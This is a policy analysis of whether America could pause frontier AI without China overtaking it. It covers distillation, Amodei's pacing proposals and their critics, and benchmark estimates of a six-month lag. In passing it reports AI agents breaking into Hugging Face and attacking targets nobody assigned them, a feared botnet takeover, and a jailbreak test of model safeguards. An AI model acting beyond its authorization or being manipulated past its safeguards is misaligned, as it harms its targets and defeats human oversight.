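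Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, doubts that even the weak claim matters much in the long run. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, he argued in mid-2026 that start-ups distil American models because they lack good training data, while large companies can draw on data from their own businesses. He expected losing access to American models to be a temporary setback, because a Chinese data industry would grow to fill the gap. Resourceful students outdo their teacher, he wrote, "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not". In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba, a large company, of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude, which made his distinction between start-ups and large companies less convincing. His point about data is more convincing, because hiring people to write training examples is much easier than building the machines that make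 advanced chips.

This argument also risks counting the same advantage twice. If American companies succeed in blocking distillation, China should fall further behind, and the larger lead would leave more room for a pause. But the pause would then slow Chinese developers less, because they would already be working without the outputs of American models. The Economist adds that American laboratories might regret pushing their rivals towards independence. Recursive self-improvement makes the forecast even harder. AI Under Heaven argues that a Chinese laboratory able to distil a self-improving system would never need to copy again, while researchers at Chinese laboratories told The Economist that self-improvement may depend on infrastructure that distillers will not have built.

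### The cost of ordinary safety rules

Even if neither claim is true, most safety regulation can withstand the objection about China, because it would add little to the cost of training a model. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten in 2025, makes this case by estimating what the leading state bills would cost. As he describes them, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act ask large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He guessed that two non-profits that do such testing spent $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, a thousandth of the cost of training GPT-6, which he put at $25 billion at least. People at AI laboratories told him that delay and complexity would bring the figure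 nearer 1 percent, and he added another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

Alexander put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one, so rules costing 2 percent would reduce it to about 9.8 to one. He equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. Because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, the drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten that lead by only three to six days. By comparison, he cites an estimate that selling China advanced chips could cut the American advantage to about two to one.

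The estimate does not apply to a halt, or to an agency that held every finished model for weeks. Alexander also suspects that safety rules might help America stay ahead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased model weights, and better protection would keep Chinese spies from stealing the weights as well as keep a hostile AI from escaping. He expects China to compete seriously on computing power by about 2035, and accepts that the fear of a Chinese lead will be a relevant objection to any rules introduced around then that are strong enough to slow American AI substantially.

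## The cases for slowing only within the American lead, and for stopping only together

Dario Amodei, PauseAI and Eliezer Yudkowsky all take seriously the warning that China might keep developing AI if America stopped alone, but they disagree on how to respond.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that two developments changed his mind about the pace of AI. First, models have improved much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. Second, in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

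He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show what can go wrong, and he believes that an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

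His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its competitors.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Antitrust law may forbid competitors to make such agreements, so they would need the government's help.
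3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Its most concrete proposal is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of future models, and a government agency could extend the period. The rule is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. The government could also block training or deployment when a model's capabilities had outgrown its safeguards. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day waiting period and has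 postponed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

### Spending the lead

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In his view, American developers can use that time for safety work but must not take longer.

Amodei's plan to slow American AI contains many measures against Chinese AI because each month's delay for Chinese developers lets American ones slow down for another month. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres from there, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also wants better protection for model weights and secret methods, and stricter measures against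 distillation. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tried to model how much of the budget his proposals would use. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively, if developers kept it up throughout the speed-up. The six-week postponement of pre-training would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland stresses that these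 are medians of wide distributions. The speed-up has barely begun, so any model of it deserves some distrust.

If the figures are roughly right, the waiting period would fit inside a six-month lead, with little time to spare. But that is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. A slowdown that long would be possible if China slowed down too, by agreement or because it had less American work to learn from. Otherwise the United States would need a much larger lead than it has.

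Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, explains how America could get a lead and describes two possible futures. In the first, the United States has tightened its chip controls, obstructed distillation and sped up its own use of AI, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When American laboratories make a breakthrough in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese developers have stayed within a few months of the frontier by using smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation, and the Communist Party uses their models for repression and hacking.

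The paper warns that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. But it recommends extending the lead, not slowing down. Amodei's September essay added the idea of using some of the lead for safety.

Anthropic also argues that the leader's nationality matters for safety. By its count, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tried a common trick for getting round models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, and American models with 8 percent. This is good evidence that the DeepSeek model was easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of an AI system. The agents that broke into Hugging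 Face belonged to an American company.

### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The New Indian Express says the listing is expected to value the company at more than two trillion dollars. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is also winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

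The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect established companies, because newcomers could not afford to comply with them. It also questions whether the evaluators would be independent. METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the magazine reports that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, Anthropic's president.

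The measures against China would also help Anthropic. Distillation lets competitors sell cheaper imitations of its models, so a crackdown on it would protect Anthropic's sales whether or not it improved safety.

Amodei's competitors Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Musk still backed the proposal, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Their support doesn't answer the charge of a cartel, since they would benefit from one too. It counts more in Amodei's favor that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, which presumably reduces its sales, and that he opposes shielding AI companies from lawsuits. His interest in the outcome is a reason to check his claims. Outsiders can check those about China's lag and chips fairly well, but they are much less able to check his belief that companies like his can build very powerful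 AI safely.

### Whether any lead would be large enough

Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, doubts that Washington would ever use its lead to slow down. On a visit there, several people told her that the United States should first get further ahead of China and would then feel more comfortable about pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer, but the implicit one seemed to be that a larger lead is always better.

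Qian thinks the reason is largely psychological. If benchmarks show China months behind, people point to its electricity, engineers, data or skill at putting AI to use, and conclude that it will soon catch up or win some other way. She argues that many of these worries mistake ambitions for achievements, and that most have little bearing on frontier progress during a slowdown. But each one gives people a new reason to wait, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. She adds that one obvious way to get further ahead is to push American AI forward through recursive self-improvement, which is what pacing should restrain.

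David Sacks fits her description well, since he kept insisting that every month mattered even after his own estimate of the American lead had grown.

Amodei fits it less well, because Anthropic has at least named a figure and took its first small steps to slow down well before the lead reached 12 months. Mowshowitz says Part 2 argues that America is already far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The waiting period would also apply whatever the size of the lead, so Congress could pass it without first agreeing on how large a lead over China is safe.

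Still, Anthropic's figure is a target for the size of the lead, and it doesn't set a point at which the United States would start using that lead to slow down. In the paper's better scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028. Qian quotes Amodei as saying that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", but a politician could also quote this to justify putting off a slowdown indefinitely.

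### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one country's efforts to make itself safer make its rival feel less safe. The rival responds, and both can end up in more danger. Several of Amodei's critics think his plan would create this dilemma, because he wants China's cooperation and also wants to deny it chips.

Falcucci argues in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that it is unrealistic to call China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. He cites research in which describing an adversary negatively made the public more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats. He concedes that the research concerned the public, not political leaders, and that export controls may be sound policy, but he objects to Amodei putting them first. Shultz (2026) is blunter in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of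 State and Ambassador to China*, accusing Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war while denying it. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, much as these critics would expect.

The New Indian Express bases a more precise version of the objection on a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The preprint models a race between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize to win. Depending on these factors, both sides may pause or both may race. In a third case, each would rather pause but fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints.

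According to The New Indian Express, Amodei assumes Subversion and tries to prevent the sprint with export controls. But in the model, Subversion ends when the laggard comes to think a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper therefore faults Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

The model describes what would make a laggard willing to pause. But export controls can be useful even if China never becomes willing, because they slow its AI development and so lengthen the time America can pause without losing its lead. The main harm would come if the controls made warnings of catastrophe harder to believe. Chinese officials who suspect that the warnings are a trick to keep China behind will discount the evidence, however good it is.

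Anthropic replies that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. The think tank IFP also recommends extending the lead, to give the US "more time and leverage" in managing the risks of automated AI research. A country that cannot win a race has less to gain from continuing it, but a country that is far behind may refuse a treaty that would keep it behind.

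Leverage also depends on having something to offer. The US could most obviously offer China relief from some of the chip controls in exchange for limits that inspectors could check. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking coordination, so it is unclear what Beijing would get for agreeing, apart from a lower risk of catastrophe.

The evidence so far does not settle how export controls affect the chances of a US-Chinese agreement to limit AI training. In September 2026, with the controls in force, the two countries agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised. This shows that export controls do not rule out all cooperation. But the channel requires neither country to give up any capability, so it was easier to agree on than limits on training would be.

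### A halt that binds China

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, democracies cannot manage it by themselves. It would give the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations. Amadori, who works for the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. He says in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that survival requires global restrictions on developing powerful AI, because restricting only its use would come too late.

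PauseAI and Yudkowsky want frontier development to stop in China as well as in America, so the usual objection that China would pull ahead during a US pause does not apply to their proposals. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, whoever builds it.

The reply becomes relevant again if America acts before a treaty exists. In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to track every advanced chip sold and quickly make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. If the policy started in the United States, he wrote, China would need to see that America was not seeking an advantage. Amodei also wants controls on where chips go, but his stated purpose is to keep America's advantage.

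Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down as well. *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project, also suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic rules, although in the group's scenario for 2040 an international agreement comes first.

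The American pause would be unilateral during the talks. If China were seven months behind and kept its present speed, a year of failed talks would leave it five months ahead. So Lifland's first step has to fit within the lead, like Amodei's pacing, and his fallback is close to Amodei's policy. They differ more over how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than any American lead, and that the US therefore probably needs an agreement with China.

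Either kind of agreement needs a way to detect cheating. The New Indian Express notes that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei takes the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement, but those talks limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks like one where an AI is answering users' questions. A treaty that shut the largest data centres would be easier to check than a speed limit, though it would also stop a lot of harmless work.

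China may not be what divides Amodei from the campaigners. Part 2 gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. A treaty that held would remove only the first. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, and presumes he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, the other two reasons are enough for Amodei to oppose such a pause, and better evidence about Chinese AI would not change his mind.

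Employees of the leading laboratories had taken a position between the two in July 2026. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked for government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. According to Fortune (2026), these tools would verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The signatories wanted restraint to apply across borders, as PauseAI did, but they shared Amodei's aim of controlling the pace rather than stopping. They asked for the tools before asking anyone to slow down, a request that both Amodei and PauseAI could support, since a limit on the pace and a treaty both depend on inspection. But the tools take time to build, and the speed-up that Amodei describes has already begun.

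### Where the disagreements lie

People who disagree about a pause because of China usually disagree about at least one of six things:

- *The size of the lag.* If China is three months behind, Amodei's waiting period could use up most or all of the lead. If it is a year behind, there is room for that and more.
- *China's independent capacity.* With enough chips, talent, power and data, Chinese developers could reach the frontier and go past it alone. If they lack one of these, a longer American halt would be safe.
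- *China's dependence on American work.* The greater the dependence, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.
- *The effect of China's own rules.* Strict rules at home could hold back Chinese developers during an American pause, but only if they restrain the training of models and not just what chatbots tell the public.
- *The course of the gap under a slowdown.* A halt, a limit on compute and a release delay would affect American and Chinese developers differently, so a lead that could survive one of them might not survive another.
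- *Beijing's response.* China might slow down too, negotiate, or take the chance to overtake. Lifland's plan depends on an American pause making China more willing to negotiate, and Anthropic's on a large American lead doing so.

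## How far Chinese models trail American ones

Estimates of the Chinese lag during 2026 range from about five weeks to eight months. Most of the spread comes from differences in what people tested and how they converted test scores into months, though the gap also changed over the year. Estimates that cover many kinds of task mostly fall between four and eight months, and six is a fair single figure.

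### From test scores to months

To measure the lag, an analyst plots the best American score to date over time and marks the best Chinese model on the same graph. The lag is the horizontal distance from that mark back to the American line, which is the time since an American model first scored at least as high.

The graph needs a single score for each model's overall capability, although nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI calculates one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using a statistical method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), explains the method. Each model gets an ability. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates strong models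 from weak ones. Software then finds the values that best fit all the known results. Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

Model scores rise in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2, released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6, released on 5 March). K3's lag is 5.3 months counting from GPT-5.3 Codex and 4.4 months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. scaling01 got the same two figures from a preliminary score, and 6.1 months after replacing the jumps with smooth trend lines. All three methods are reasonable, so a difference of a month or two between published estimates may mean very little.

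The lag looks back, whereas catch-up time looks forward. If both countries improve at steady rates, then:

- lag = gap in points ÷ American points per year
- catch-up time = gap in points ÷ Chinese points per year

When K3 came out, the American leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, so the gap was 5.2 points. American developers, at 14 points a year, cover that distance in 4.4 months. Chinese developers would need 8.8 months if they moved half as fast. But the best Chinese score had just risen by almost 11 points in seven and a half months, and at that speed they would need only three and a half months. scaling01 used a longer stretch of data and expected Chinese models to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model that spring, in March 2027, almost eight months after K3. These forecasts differ because they are based on different speeds, and speed depends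 on chips, talent and access to American work.

### The main measurements

Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model and counts the days since the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The data run to about the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

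Applying the same rule to the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026 gives an average lag of about six months for January to August. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a November lag of six to seven months on Epoch's index, based on comparing Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests.

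US government testers found a slightly longer lag in the spring. CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and published its results on 1 May. It judged the model about eight months behind, roughly level with GPT-5. The tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and each field had equal weight. CAISI estimates ability much as Epoch does, but with a simpler formula, in which the chance of solving a task depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

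chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then rescales the ability scores so that every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the day before DeepSeek's model, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

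Two months later the lag looked shorter. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June under its new name, Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published an estimate of the lag only for the hacking skill of open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 465*). On 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The lag was a little longer on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

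The widest recent gap is on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, which scores models out of 100. Ahmed reports that in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. That gap is large, but converting it into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 47 on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so its older scores can't be used to find that date. The headline of Ahmed's article allows for a lag of up to nine months.

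### How 2.7 percent became "effectively closed"

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, described the gap as "effectively closed" at 2.7 percent. The figure comes from the leaderboard Arena, where users vote between answers from two unnamed models. In March 2026, the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent of the Chinese rating.

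Arena's ratings work like those in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and it gives the chance that one side wins:

chance that the American answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Arena's rating scale starts at an arbitrary point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the two models would score 503 and 464, and the same 39-point gap would be 8.4 percent. If it subtracted 1,400, the gap would be 61 percent. In both cases, users would still choose the American answer 56 times in 100. The 2.7 percent figure is therefore as meaningless as saying that 20°C is twice as warm as 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

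The 56 percent figure matters, especially to anyone selling chatbots. It's much weaker evidence about the abilities that worry supporters of a moratorium, such as hacking or automated research, because few Arena users ask for help with such tasks or could judge the answers.

In a similar comparison in October, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea put Chinese models just 3 percent behind, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks, and Anthropic's best model had scored 83.4. LiveBench scores at least have a real zero, but they also have a ceiling, and near it a small difference in marks can reflect a larger difference in ability. If the scores are marks out of 100, the DeepSeek model lost 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's. Both countries'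 models were at or near the ceiling on three school mathematics competitions in CAISI's spring evaluation. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 between 96 and 100, so those tests could hardly have shown a lag if there was one.

### Kimi K3 and the sawtooth

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's general text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, while costing 40 percent less. On the Artificial Analysis index, it came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 scored between Fable 5, then 37 days old, and Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, which gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

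scaling01 doubts that this index measures general ability. In July, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 percent of its weight, and the company chooses the weights itself. The blogger considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness. The ECI, which gives hard and discriminating tests their due, put K3 four to five months behind.

But even the ECI figure understates China's usual lag if people quote it only on the day of a Chinese release, because the lag then grows by one day each day until a better Chinese model comes out. By Epoch's rule and its September scores, the best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with a lag of 7.1 months. K3 cut this to 4.4 months the next day. By 1 September the lag had grown back to 5.9 months because no Chinese model had beaten K3, even though no American model in Epoch's table had beaten Fable 5 either.

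New American records widen the gap in points and so add to the catch-up time, but they don't change the lag, which depends on when American models passed K3's level. By November, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Moonshot had an improved K3, but it was 18 points below the leader on the same index where the original had ranked third in July.

The lag therefore falls suddenly with each strong Chinese release and climbs again afterwards. From January to August 2026 it moved between 4.4 and 7.7 months, and Axios' headline described one of the low points. The lag fell from 7.7 months on 30 March to 4.4 months the next day, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, so an official could have alarmed or reassured Congress by choosing which day's figure to quote.

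### What the estimates miss

All these measurements compare release dates, but laboratories use their best models internally before selling them, and sometimes never sell them at all. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. The company launched it under a restricted programme on 7 April. The general public got Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview. Chinese developers presumably hold finished models for a while too, so the measurements are off only by the difference between American and Chinese holding times. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in America could add a month to the true lag.

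Held-back models can affect the catch-up time far more than the lag. If Mythos Preview counts from the day Anthropic's employees had it, American capability passed K3's level on 24 February rather than 5 March, which adds only nine days to K3's lag. But the catch-up time is measured to the best American model, released or not, which could be well ahead of anything on sale. In July, scaling01 presumed that Anthropic and OpenAI had already finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Anthropic's later pause on general releases would hide more of the American lead, because a laboratory can keep improving models that outsiders cannot test.

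Developers can also prepare a model for well-known tests. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, using benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of which were not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro solved 74 percent and Opus 4.6 solved 79 percent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. Zhipu also placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

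Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for public tests than American companies with closed models do. CAISI's results fit that suspicion but don't prove it, because PortBench may be harder than SWE-bench Verified, and harder tests tend to widen the gaps between models' scores. CAISI is also part of a government that wants America to lead, although it did reproduce the score DeepSeek reported on a public science test to check that it was running the model properly.

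A company can get a similar advantage by choosing which results to publish. Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, none tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and hardly any tested serious mathematics.

The choice matters because the lag varies between fields. K3 led the world at building web pages, but it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was also weak at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in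 the Chrome browser. The best American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes on the target machine, for about 20 of the flaws, and K3 achieved it for none.

CAISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall, so hacking is not always where Chinese models are weakest. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best American models. That makes K3 much less reliable, but a criminal could make repeated attempts.

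The hacking tests probably overstate the practical gap for misuse. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, to find out the most they could do. The public gets versions that refuse more, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

Some reports also treat "open-weight" and "Chinese" as the same thing. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months and Epoch AI's average of four months for January to May 2026 both measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the average was six months. The confusion usually does little harm, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. But OpenAI has published open-weight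 models, and Alibaba sold access to its Qwen3-Max without publishing the parameters. If China's best developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, the lag for open-weight models would grow even while China was catching up.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gives K3 a 90 percent confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7. American models passed the bottom of that range seven months before K3 and the top less than three months before it, so the uncertainty in K3's score alone covers most of the estimates of the lag in July. Epoch's revisions also change the estimated lag. Its older calculation never found a lag below four months. But by its September 2026 scores, DeepSeek's R1 beat the September 2024 preview of OpenAI's o1 and lost only to the full version released that December. That would make R1's lag about five weeks on the day of its release.

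### Whether the gap narrowed in 2026

| Measure | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, hacking, open-weight models (quoted by Clark) | 6–10 months, most of 2025 | 4–7 months, mid-2026 | Narrower |
| CAISI, several fields | about 8 months, April | about 6 months, June | Narrower |
| ECI, by Epoch's rule and Epoch AI's September scores | 6.7 months, 1 January | 5.9 months, 1 September | Slightly narrower |
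| ECI, as reported by Ahmed | – | 6–7 months, November | Back to about January's level |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months, July | 18 points, November | Wider, but the method changed |
| LiveBench and similar scores (The Business Times) | 15 percent, early 2026 | 3 percent, October | Narrower |

On the broadest measure, the ECI, the gap narrowed until the summer, then widened again, and ended the year at about the size it began. The lower end of David Sacks's June estimate of six to nine months agrees with these figures. The average gap for 2026 is about a month shorter than Epoch's average since 2023, but Epoch's average includes the long lag behind GPT-4, so the difference does not show that China was steadily catching up.

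The gap in hacking narrowed more clearly than the overall gap, at least up to July, but Chinese models never caught up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two CAISI trend lines since early 2025, both rising, with the Chinese line always below the American one. The drop in CAISI's estimate of the overall gap, from eight months to six, is weaker evidence of narrowing because CAISI evaluated different Chinese models each time. Its results for GLM-5.2 also left out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79.

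The sawtooth may also help explain why, as Qian notes, people kept describing China as "catching up" while evaluations consistently put its models behind. For a few weeks after each strong Chinese release, China's models can be both catching up and still behind. There were several such releases in 2026.

Lea's figures most strongly suggest that China is catching up, and he concludes that its progress casts doubt on whether America can sustain its AI supremacy in the long term. His evidence for October is a 2.3-point gap on one leaderboard, where only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. He cautions that such rankings shift.

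## Chips, talent, power and data available to Chinese developers

Chinese developers are about six months behind while using American chips in many of their data centres and learning from American models. That lag is a poor guide to how far they could get by themselves. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and similar means. People who expect China to win often add electricity to the homegrown list. Of these four, China is shortest of compute.

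### Two bottlenecks in chipmaking

A chip factory makes circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a coated silicon disc. Finer patterns fit more transistors onto each chip and let it do more computing with the same electricity. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has built lithography machines that use it. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours.

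SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has to use older machines. It can still make fairly advanced chips, but more of them are faulty and the working ones perform worse than those from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all the best AI chips. The AI Futures Project calls catching up fully "a daunting task".

The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. An AI chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and if they arrive slowly the processor sits idle. Manufacturers reduce this delay by stacking memory chips beside the processor, which gives the data many more paths. China can't make enough of this memory, and American rules have banned its sale there since December 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, put Chinese-made memory into only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026. The rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling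 or slower substitutes. Better lithography alone therefore wouldn't let Huawei make many more useful chips, because it would run out of memory for them.

Huawei's engineers have done well with the parts they can get. The AI Futures Project judged some of Huawei's chips almost as good as Nvidia's H100, but those chips used wafers from TSMC. Even with TSMC's wafers and South Korean memory, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needed about twice as much silicon and memory as Nvidia's servers to do the same work, and it would probably need more with Chinese parts.

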